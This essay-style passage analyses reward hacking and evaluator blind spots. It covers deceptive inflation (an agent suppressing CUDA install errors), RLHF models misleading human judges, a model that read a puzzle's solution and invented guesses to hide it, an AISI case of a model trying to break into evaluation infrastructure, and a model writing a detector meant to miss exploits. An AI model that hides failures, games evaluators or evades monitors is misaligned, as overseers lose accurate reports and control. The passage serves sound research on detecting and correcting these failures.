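### Repairing the evaluation, the system or both

If the test faults only the evaluation, the remedy is a better evaluation. CAISI suggests restricting internet access, adding checks that the system doesn't know about, stating the rules clearly and using a second judge to fail any attempt that breaks them. It warns that no single fix suits every case. Blocking the internet, for example, also stops a model from consulting documentation that a human expert would use. These fixes may be enough for somebody who only wants a valid measurement, since evaluators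 can discard the affected runs and score the rest.

Installing a side camera makes the score more accurate but leaves the policy as it was, so somebody who wants a robot that grasps also needs to train it further on the corrected verdicts. Moya and colleagues show why delay can make this harder. In their analysis, accepted errors push training towards more of the same, and the push grows with their share of all accepted responses, other things being equal. Hovering that has become common therefore tends to become more common, unless what the policy learns from its correct attempts pushes the other way.

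Retraining with the old evaluator alone does not work either. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking a loss of correct responses. Their remedy audits some of the accepted responses to check whether they were really correct, and uses the results to correct the direction of training. It works only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the flawed reward. In experiments on simple decision problems and a language model, it reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses. For the hand, this would mean checking some passes from the side and training the policy on the results.

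*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, suggests when repairing the evaluation is most urgent. A verifier can select training demonstrations, rank policies, supply the reward, or decide during operation whether to allow an action. In the last two roles, it scores candidates that come from a search for its errors, so one rare blind spot can make it useless.

AISI, the British institute, argues that the more fundamental fix is to train models not to cheat. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In one case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage. No wrong result passed,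 so the blind-spot test doesn't flag this case, and correcting the misconfiguration would leave a model that might try the same thing elsewhere.

### When two evaluators disagree

Repairing an evaluation presupposes knowing which evaluation is right. Suppose a program that adds up a shop's sales passes its test suite, but the shop's owner rejects it. If she rejects it because the totals leave out refunds, she and the suite's author both wanted correct totals, and the suite missed an error that she noticed. If she rejects it because the code is hard to maintain, the suite may have done all its author meant it to do, and the two evaluators have different standards. The program passes because of a blind spot only in the first case, although the suite and the owner give the same verdicts in both.

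Real disagreements between evaluators mix blind spots with differences in what each evaluator is meant to judge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the automated grader's pass rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and these may have passed the grader because of a blind spot. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the grader was never meant to judge.

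The maintainers' verdicts were uncertain too. When METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only about 68 per cent. METR scaled its figures to allow for this, but the adjustment corrects averages and can't show whether the maintainers were right about a particular change. Neither evaluator had the fuller view, since the maintainers could read the code but not run the projects' tests, and the grader ran tests but could not judge style. Without a shared standard, it would be arbitrary to say that the changes exploited the grader and not that the maintainers were too strict.

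Researchers can settle the matter by deciding in advance whose judgment counts as correct. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model grades answers against a list of criteria during training, and a newly credited criterion counts as an error when every member of a stronger reference panel rejects it. In medicine and science, the panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the new credits given by the stronger of two training graders, with no upward trend. The policy trained with the weaker grader reached its best score at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

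Requiring a unanimous panel guards against one strict judge, but it cannot catch a mistake that the panel shares with the training grader. Yin argues that a second language model is not an independent check on the first because the two tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. A wrong answer that both the grader and the panel accepted would count as progress, just as the hovering hand would have if OpenAI had asked more people to watch the same clips.

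## Whether passing through a blind spot counts as deception

The people who judged the simulated hand falsely believed that it was holding the object. Some people think this false belief is what makes the hovering an exploit, and that the evaluators' blind spot matters only because it allowed the belief to form. On their view, an exploit differs from a legitimate solution in giving its judge a wrong picture of what happened. OpenAI's description of the hand as tricking the evaluators suggests something similar, but tricking usually implies intent, and it is far from obvious that a robot hand does anything on purpose.

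### Definitions with and without intention

In a 2024 survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues define AI deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not mention intention, and Lang and colleagues base their own mathematical definition on it. The hand's behavior meets Park and Goldstein's definition. Many clips gave people the same false belief, and hovering in front of the object spread during training because it earned reward, which is an outcome other than the truth. If the hand had drifted there only once, during the random movements of early training, somebody might have formed a false belief, but the definition would not apply because the effect would not have been systematic.

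The traditional philosophical account of deception requires an intention to mislead. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, summarise it as a deliberate attempt to make somebody believe a false proposition. Lying is narrower. Under the traditional definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. The hand cannot have lied, because a statement requires language or some other conventional sign. A man who fakes a limp hasn't lied either, though he may well have deceived people. People can also deceive by telling the truth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Mary had a date with her former boyfriend Valentino last night. When John asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she truthfully replies that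 he has been ill for two weeks.

Someone can try to mislead and fail, or mislead without intending to. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by chance the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied but has not deceived them about where the comrade is. By Park and colleagues' definition, a failed attempt to mislead isn't deception, whereas an unintended false impression can be. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, also counted actions that convey a false impression as deception, and said that deception "can be inadvertent".

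Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply to AI systems. They define deception, including the intention behind it, using structural causal games, which model how agents' decisions and their consequences depend on each other. These models let us examine intention by changing one thing and asking what else would change. Suppose the evaluators would have believed there was a grasp whatever the hand did. Hovering would then have earned no more than waving about, so hovering was worthwhile only because it produced the false belief. This suggests that the system made the hand hover in order to produce that belief.

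However, the reasoning assumes an agent that would change its behaviour if its incentives changed. The training process would change, but a finished policy only turns the robot's inputs into movements, and would keep hovering. I think saying that such a policy intends anything stretches the word, although people can reasonably disagree. Language models are a little easier to study because some write out their reasoning, which researchers have treated as evidence of intention. Chen and colleagues caution that it is uncertain whether such text reveals genuine intentions. When an AI doesn't know about its evaluator, whether its solution can be an exploit is a separate question from whether it can be deception.

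### Whether a program can be deceived

Many evaluators, such as test suites, have no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we cannot lie to something we believe is not a person, such as a goldfish or a robot, but we can lie to people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. Those answers misinform the bank's staff.

The same reasoning applies to a test suite. If a faulty program passes and a developer concludes from the report that it works, only the developer has a false belief. If the result is used directly as a training reward and nobody ever reads it, nobody has a false belief. The program may still have passed because of a blind spot, since a suite with the same standard and more informative tests would have failed it. People who think exploits require deception must say either that this isn't an exploit until somebody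 relies on the result, or that software can be deceived.

Chen and colleagues take the second option. Their definition comes from biology, where researchers describe signals without assuming that animals have intentions. A harmless snake, for example, may have the same bands as a venomous one and benefit when birds avoid it. For AI systems, Chen and colleagues require that a signal leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits or could benefit the system, that the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that this belief doesn't match the system's own. The receiver can be a person, another AI system or an evaluation system, and they suggest that the boat in CoastRunners was in effect sending signals to its reward function.

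This definition has two difficulties. The scoring program in CoastRunners counted the targets correctly, so it is hard to say what it got wrong. The definition also compares the receiver's belief with the system's, so it doesn't quite avoid assuming mental states, although Chen and colleagues want it to. With the robot hand, we would have to decide whether the policy believed that it was not holding the object.

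Chen and colleagues' distinction between reward hacking and deception seems more useful. For them, reward hacking means exploiting a loophole, while deception means manipulating beliefs through signals, and reward hacking can give rise to deception. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, also treats the two separately, though it makes deception one of six kinds of reward hacking. It uses "evaluation gaming" for a model that stores the expected answers instead of computing them, and "deception" for a model that reads the solution to a word puzzle from a file and then invents plausible guesses to hide this. Of the 5,021 test items, 1,976 are labelled evaluation gaming and 407 deception. These counts depend on what the makers of the underlying datasets collected, so they don't measure how common either behaviour is.

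A language model that grades answers falls somewhere between a test suite and a person. It can write that a program handles empty inputs correctly when the program crashes on them, so its assessment can contain an identifiable false statement, whether or not we call that statement a belief.

### Apparent and true return

Lang and colleagues turn the idea of a false impression into mathematics. As before, the evaluator sees only O(s), but s is now everything that happens in one attempt, and G(s) is its true return, the total reward that it deserves. The evaluator's belief gives a probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each possible course of events s′. The apparent return is the average true return under this belief:

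G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′.

For example, if an evaluator thinks a quiet attempt is equally likely to have earned 10 or nothing, the attempt's apparent return is 5, whatever it really earned.

For a policy π, J(π) is the average true return over its attempts and J_obs(π) is the average apparent return. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator compares attempts by their apparent returns, with the same kind of formula as the 2017 work on human comparisons. The choices depend only on apparent returns, so the reward model learns those returns, up to a constant. If comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same observation, training favours the policy with the highest J_obs, even if another policy has a higher J.

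The overestimation error, written E⁺(s), has a counterpart in the underestimation error E⁻(s), the amount by which G_obs(s) falls short of G(s). Each is zero when the mistake goes the other way, and E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages for a policy. Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the reference policy.
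- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference policy.

Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

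Their main theorem, Theorem 4.5, covers cases where partial observation leads training to a suboptimal policy. Suppose the policy π* is truly optimal but doesn't have the highest apparent return, and the policy π_obs has the highest apparent return but isn't truly optimal. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. An attempt cannot be overestimated and underestimated at once, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

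E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Now write this equation for π_obs, subtract the same equation for π*, and rearrange the terms:

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π_obs looks better and π* is better. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive too. If it is the bracket with the overestimation errors, π_obs has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return, which is deceptive inflation. If it is the bracket with the underestimation errors, π_obs has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return, which is overjustification. (Readers who check the paper's appendix will find the inequality between the true returns printed the wrong way round in the last step, but the argument needs it as given here.)

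Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a single inequality. An inferior policy can look optimal only if the evaluator's error favours it over the best policy by at least as much as the true return it gives up. Their version attaches a reward directly to each observation, without an intermediate belief. The inequality therefore also holds for a test suite, which has no beliefs but can still give a score that is too high by a measurable amount. The theorem doesn't settle whether "deceptive" is the right word, because its proof uses only averages, which don't show why a policy behaves as it does.

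### How suspicion changes what pays

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but if a suppressed attempt fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

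The true return is 1 for the drivers alone, 11 for both installations, −4 for a failure that shows in the log and −4 − r for a hidden one, where r is an extra penalty for hiding it. With r set to 1, as in the paper's main experiments, a hidden failure is worth −5. When the log ends after the drivers, the evaluator thinks with probability h that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it stopped. The apparent return of such a log is therefore

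(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h.

A visible failure has an apparent return of −4, so hiding a failure looks better when 1 − 6h > −4, or h < 5/6. For any penalty r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r). The table shows the effect on each policy as a whole when CUDA has a 50 or 10 per cent chance of installing.

| Chance of success | After the drivers, the agent | True return | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
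|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 0.5 | installs normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | installs with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 0.1 | installs normally | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | installs with errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 0.5, the best policy is to install normally, for a true return of 3.5. If the evaluator's suspicion h is 0.5, hiding errors appears to return 4.5, so training selects it. Hiding errors has an average overestimation of 1.5, compared with zero for the normal installation, so it is deceptive inflation. If h is 0.9, the apparent return of hiding errors falls to 3.3 and training selects the normal installation. The agent's options and the gap in the log are the same in both cases, so whether the blind spot is worth exploiting depends on how suspicious the evaluator is.

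More suspicion doesn't always help. When the chance of success is only 0.1, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. An evaluator with h at 0.9 wrongly concludes that this probably hides a failure and gives it an apparent return of −4.4. Training then selects the normal installation because its failures are visible, even though it usually fails. The underestimation drops from 5.4 to zero and the true return drops from 1 to −2.5, so this is overjustification.

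Lang and colleagues simulated two of these cases, with h at 0.5 for the 50 per cent chance and at 0.9 for the 10 per cent chance. They trained a reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices and computed the best policy for that reward. The results matched the theory. The other apparent returns in the table follow from their formulas.

An evaluator who knew the agent's policy could avoid the mistake. If she knows that the agent always suppresses errors, a log that ends after the drivers can mean only a hidden failure, so h is 1 and the apparent return is −5, which is correct. The log still has the gap, but she no longer overestimates the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J in general for an evaluator who knows the policy and reasons perfectly, though they call these assumptions unrealistic.

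Another approach is to give the training algorithm the evaluator's beliefs on seeing each log, so that it can account for them. In simulations, this led to the best policy in three out of four cases, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck. In the fourth case, with a 50 per cent chance of success and h at 0.5, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices can be used to infer only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward model can therefore overvalue success with errors suppressed and still fit every choice.

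In a companion example, an agent installs Python and then has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so silence can mean either that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never installed it. If the evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that silence means success, training selects a policy that skips NumPy, with an overestimation of 4.5. If she puts the chance at 10 per cent, training selects a policy that fills the log with detail she doesn't want. In both cases training misses the best policy, which installs NumPy and logs only errors. The policy that skips NumPy meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The name "overjustification" can mislead, because a policy that justifies nothing to anyone still qualifies if underestimation and true return both fall.

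### When blind-spot dependence and deception come apart

The blind-spot test applies to attempts that pass or fail, while deceptive inflation concerns averages. Suppose that the evaluator in the CUDA example passes every attempt whose apparent return is above a certain mark. The chance of success and h are both 0.5, so a log that ends after the drivers has an apparent return of −2. If the pass mark is −3, hidden failures pass, though the evaluator would have failed them if it had learned that they were worth −5. The policy of hiding errors then both shows deceptive inflation and produces blind-spot passes.

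If we raise the pass mark to 0, hidden failures no longer pass, so the policy has no blind-spot passes. It still shows deceptive inflation, because its failures look less bad than they are. Deception in Lang and colleagues' sense can therefore occur without blind-spot dependence. So can deception in the traditional sense, or at least attempts at it. For example, an agent may claim that its program works, but the program doesn't pass if the evaluator finds the bug.

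Blind-spot dependence can also occur without deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues give an example of an optimal policy that looks better than it is, in which the evaluator can't tell outcome A from B, or C from D. If A to D are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0 (invented numbers), B is the best option, because aiming for A usually fails and produces D. An evaluator who thinks A and B equally likely gives B an apparent return of 8, and training correctly selects it. If the pass mark is 7, this is a blind-spot pass, because B would fail at its true value of 6. But there is no deceptive inflation relative to the best policy, because B is the best policy.

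Another of their examples is closer to what people ordinarily mean by hiding something. An attempt sometimes starts in a bad state through no fault of the agent. The agent can collect a small reward on its way to the goal, but this detour shows the evaluator where it started. If it goes straight to the goal, the evaluator can't tell whether it started in the bad state or a good one. If the bad start gives a reward of −10, a good start gives 2 and the detour gives 2, then, ignoring discounting, taking the detour from the bad start has a true and apparent return of −8. Going straight to the goal from there has a true return of −10, but an apparent return of −4 to an evaluator who thinks both starts are equally likely. Training therefore selects a policy that goes straight to the goal, giving up a real reward of 2 to hide the bad start.

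Here, as with the suppressed error messages, the evaluator may be unsure what happened without believing anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether deception has to create false beliefs or can consist in keeping people from true ones. Park and colleagues' wording fits these examples only if an unduly high estimate counts as a false belief.

The model that secretly read the solution to its word puzzle is harder to classify. If the evaluator only wanted the right word, the model succeeded but deceived her about how it found the answer. If she wanted the model to work out the word from its guesses, it didn't do the task, and the answer passed because she didn't see the model open the file. The model hid the same thing in both cases, but only an evaluator with the stricter standard would call the answer a blind-spot pass.

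Neither blind-spot dependence nor deception implies the other. The hovering hand shows both by Park and colleagues' definition of deception, but perhaps only blind-spot dependence by the traditional one, so it is a poor example for deciding whether blind-spot dependence or deception is what matters. Deception is a natural basis for blame, and it can explain why hiding a failure seems worse than failing openly. It is less suited to deciding whether a task was done, because an agent can do a task well and still be dishonest about it.

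### Evidence from human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether ordinary training from human feedback makes language models more accurate or only more convincing. They distinguish misleading people from merely exploiting a reward. In their classification, the boat in the lagoon only exploited its reward, as did a system that learned to write barely readable summaries because an automatic measure scored them highly.

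The researchers gave language models two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for difficult problems, each with 34 hidden tests on average. The researchers compared models with about 7 billion parameters before and after training. For the questions, they trained against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from the public's votes on chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and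 another's.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task, did not tell the evaluators which model had produced an output, and paid them more for correct judgements. The evaluators approved the models' outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

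| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

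The share of wrong outputs that people judged correct was measured only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it can't have risen because the trained model failed on different questions. After training, the question-answering models more often cherry-picked or made up evidence, and the programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

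The programming result is relevant to whether a test suite can be deceived. The training reward for programs came only from tests, which form no beliefs. But people who later examined the programs approved more of the wrong ones, so training against the tests produced false beliefs in those people.

Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended", meaning that the developers didn't intend it. They don't claim that the models intended it. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3 per cent on a standard measure at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models trained from ordinary rewards. Evidence about deliberately planted bad behaviour evidently doesn't carry over to those models, though this doesn't show that they lacked intentions.

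The evaluators could read the passage and run the programs, so any blind spot came from information they had but did not use in the time available. Wen and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with the correct answers, but did not show them the errors they had missed and ask them to judge again. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the evaluators held false beliefs, but only indirect evidence that they would have changed their verdicts after seeing the errors. The models were also small and are now old.

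Later work has shifted towards agents that use tools. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a language model, asked to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector, wrote credible ones designed to miss subtle exploits. This is closer to the traditional account of deception than anything in Wen and colleagues' results, because the flaw served a purpose and the person who asked for the detector would have had to find it themselves.

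Li and colleagues attribute deception by agents to evaluation based mainly on final results. They add a second model, a monitor, which reads everything the agent did and looks for deception to report. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalises the agent when it confirms them. They prove that with a perfect verifier the agent stops deceiving if the expected penalty exceeds whatever it gains from the evaluator's errors, relative to an honest optimal policy. In the CUDA example this gain is 1.5, the amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy of hiding errors. In experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, they report that the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0 per cent at reducing deception in role-playing tasks, and by 39.8 per cent at completing shopping tasks without deception. The verifier in these experiments was itself a language model with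 some automatic checks, so it could have blind spots too. The guarantee still holds when the verifier's scores contain small errors, but not when the errors are large enough for a false report from the monitor to score better than a true one.

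## How to show that a success depends on what the evaluator missed

Showing that a success depended on a blind spot requires information that the evaluator lacked or did not use. For the simulated hand, a side camera or a measurement of the gap between hand and object would provide it. A developer also needs outside information even with a training log of every task, answer, verdict and change to the system. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only such a log can be guaranteed to find the errors that a verifier has accepted.

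### What a complete training record leaves open

Their verifier is a fixed program that gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts four answers to a programming problem, A, B, C and D, and rejects all others. The rejected answers must be wrong, but each accepted answer could be correct or wrong, so 2⁴ = 16 ways of labelling the four fit the verifier's behaviour.

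The earlier point that a monitor cannot tell from the record whether any accepted errors exist follows from Proposition 4.1. Suppose two training runs start from the same model and use the same random numbers, one in a world where all four answers are correct and the other in a world where only A and B are. Because the true labels never enter training, both runs pick the same problem, the model gives the same answer, the verifier returns the same verdict, and training makes the same change to the model. The two models are still identical at the next step, so this repeats and the runs leave identical records. If a monitor that reads only the record raises an alarm in 30 per cent of runs that contain accepted errors, it also raises one in 30 per cent of runs that contain none.

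Proposition 4.2 supposes that the developer knows some accepted answers are wrong and wants to find out which. In one possible world only A and B are correct, and in another only C and D are. Both worlds contain errors and leave the same record, so a monitor that labels A correct is right in one and wrong in the other. Its chances of mislabelling A in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong about A at least half the time.

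Proposition 4.3 explains why the verifier's feedback alone cannot guarantee a safe repair. Suppose a developer adds a correction to training that depends only on the record. If A and B are correct, it must reduce the combined probability of C and D, not that of A and B. If C and D are correct, it must do the reverse. The record is the same in both cases, so the correction is too, and it cannot meet both requirements. The same problem affects the common practice of penalising a model for moving far from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the error rate can change, but it does not favour a fall over a rise.

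These results rule out any method that works regardless of what the correct answers are. A monitor can still succeed on a particular task if somebody builds in knowledge of what the task requires. Suppose a verifier checks only the last digit of a sum and accepts 25 as the answer to 7 + 8. Anybody who can add will find the mistake in the record, so a monitor needs outside knowledge of addition but no new observations. Similarly, an engineer with a log of the hand's joint angles and the object's position could calculate the gap between hand and object, whereas a log of front-camera clips might not be enough.

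The propositions cover only whether there are errors the verifier accepts. A developer who finds some still has to work out whether the verifier missed a fact or rewarded the wrong thing.

### Auditing some of the accepted responses

The correction Moya and colleagues propose relies on audits, which check the true outcome using information the verifier did not have.

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response. It is the sum of p_G, the probability of a correct response, and p_H, the probability of an accepted error. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters in the direction g, which raises p fastest. The audits give an estimate of h, the direction that raises p_H fastest. Simply moving away from h could make correct responses rarer too, because both kinds of response depend on the same parameters. The researchers therefore first remove the part of h that lies along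 g:

v = h − ((g · h) / (g · g)) × g.

Training then moves in the direction g − λv, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because v is at right angles to g, subtracting λv does not change how fast p rises, at least for a very small step. Whatever the correction takes away from accepted errors must therefore go to correct responses.

Suppose ordinary training would raise the acceptance rate by 2 percentage points over some short period, 1.5 from accepted errors and 0.5 from correct responses. A correction that shifts 1 point of this growth from accepted errors to correct responses would make errors rise by 0.5 points and correct responses by 1.5. A correction that shifts 2 points would make errors fall by 0.5 points and correct responses rise by 2.5. The acceptance rate rises by 2 points in all three cases, so the developer could not use it to tell them apart.

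The theorem that guarantees this result assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. In practice, developers can audit a random sample and give each error they find more weight. If they audit a quarter of accepted responses, each error counts four times. This gives the right direction on average, although a single small sample can be misleading. Random selection matters because the estimate leaves out any accepted response that could not have been selected, however many others the developers check.

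The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave the model six digits, all 1s and 2s, and rules for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so a complete answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also included a hint with the last two digits right and at least one mistake in the first ten, so a model that copied the hint passed with a wrong answer. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 320 responses in total, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows the average results on test prompts, in per cent.

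| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Verifier's reward alone | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Correction, auditing all accepted responses | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Correction, auditing half | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Correction, auditing a quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

The acceptance rate is about 99 per cent in the last four rows, although the share of correct answers ranges from 2 to 97 per cent. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them. The step that removes part of h mattered less than the theory might suggest. Under full auditing, the correction reached 98.4 per cent correct without this step, slightly more than with it. The model did improve sooner with the step, reaching 85.0 per cent correct after five rounds on a separate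 set of prompts, against 65.6 per cent without it.

The verifier's blind spot is easy to identify here because comparing all 12 digits with the right answer would have applied the same standard to more of the response. But the blind spot was deliberate, and every prompt contained a hint that led straight to it. The audits also had exact labels. The experiment shows that audits can steer a small model away from a known blind spot, but it does not test whether people who audit real work would recognise an unplanned error.

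Accepted errors also don't always take over. In simpler simulated decision problems, the researchers varied the initial share of errors among accepted responses and trained on the verifier's reward alone. When the share started at 50 per cent, correct responses became rarer throughout training. At 30 per cent, they became more common at first and then rarer, and at 10 per cent they kept becoming more common. Neither a rising pass rate nor a blind spot in the verifier is therefore evidence that a system has learned to depend on that blind spot.

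### The steps of a check

The published methods suggest a check with four steps:

1. State the intended outcome. For the hand, this could be that the fingers are holding the object at the end of the clip.
2. List what the evaluator received and what it had to judge. The people judging the hand received short clips from one viewpoint and chose the better of two.
3. Rescore the same behaviours, by the same standard, with an independent source that has more information.
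4. Ask whether the new source shares the blind spot.

It is best to state the outcome before looking at the solutions that scored well. Otherwise, someone who dislikes a surprising solution can add a requirement afterwards and claim that the evaluator missed it. For example, a Go player who disliked Move 37 could have decided that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo's win would then have seemed to depend on the referee not noticing that the move was on the fifth.

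The rescoring should use recordings of the original attempts, because a policy might behave differently on a new set. It should also include some attempts that the evaluator marked as failures and some that are known to be genuine successes, since these show how often the new source is wrong. Human evaluators may also change their minds when they see the same clip twice, even without new information. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected some changes that their own projects had already accepted. The person running the check can measure this by showing some of the original clips again without the side view. If the evaluator reverses 30 of 70 passes with the side view and 5 of 70 without it, the extra information probably accounts for about 25 of the reversals.

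Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer draws 20 passes at random from many thousands and finds that 8 are failures. The best estimate is that 40 per cent of passes are failures, but a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. Even if all 20 are genuine, up to about 14 per cent of passes could still be failures, so an audit of this size could easily miss a rare exploit.

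Whether the new source shares the evaluator's blind spot depends on how that source gets its information. More people watching the front-camera clips would have the same blind spot, for example, but an answer key for maths problems doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the working.

### Withholding a known answer from the verifier

With an answer key, researchers can measure a blind spot that would normally be hidden. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) did this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* for a common way of saving money on language models. A cheap model, the student, answers every question, and a second model, the verifier, checks each answer. If the verifier rejects an answer, a more expensive model answers instead. The researchers used maths problems with known answers and showed the verifier each problem and the student's working, but not the known answer. They then compared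 every answer with the key to find the blind-spot rate, which is the share of the student's wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the verifier throughout, the share of wrong answers it accepted on school-level problems rose from 12 per cent (95 per cent interval 8 to 17) for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent (44 to 66) for one with 14 billion. The rates for the three largest students, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to separate. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a stronger student makes subtler mistakes. But stronger students also usually give fewer wrong answers, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more accepted errors overall. If, for illustration, a weak student got half its answers wrong and a strong one got a tenth wrong, accepted errors would make up 6 per cent of all the weak student's answers (12 per cent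 of a half) and 5.5 per cent of the strong student's (55 per cent of a tenth).

On harder problems, with a 7-billion-parameter student, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42 per cent of wrong answers, while the stronger verifiers gpt-4.1 and gpt-5-mini accepted between 5 and 9 per cent. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46 per cent of all answers, although only 39 per cent were wrong. These figures imply that about 9 of the 46 points were correct answers, or roughly 15 per cent of all the correct ones. A check that used gpt-4.1 as its independent source would therefore count some correct solutions as blind-spot passes.

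The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter student on replacements for the answers that gpt-4o-mini had rejected. The verifier's estimate of the share of wrong answers delivered to users stayed at about 3 per cent. Measured against the key, the true share ranged from 14 to 32 per cent, compared with around 13 per cent when the student received no training. This resembles the limit in Proposition 4.1, because the developer's measurements all came from the verifier and could not show that the system was getting worse. The training damaged the student and the verifier missed much of the damage, but the student did not learn to exploit the verifier. The result comes from a single training run.

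The method gives strong evidence of blind-spot dependence but leaves out one step. The verifier and the key judged the correctness of the same answers, but the researchers did not show the verifier the key and ask it to judge again. We therefore have to assume that it would have changed its verdict, which is very likely when an answer is plainly wrong. The two standards also differ slightly, because the key checks only the final answer. A verifier that rejects a right answer because of faulty working looks mistaken against the key, but it may have been applying a stricter rule.

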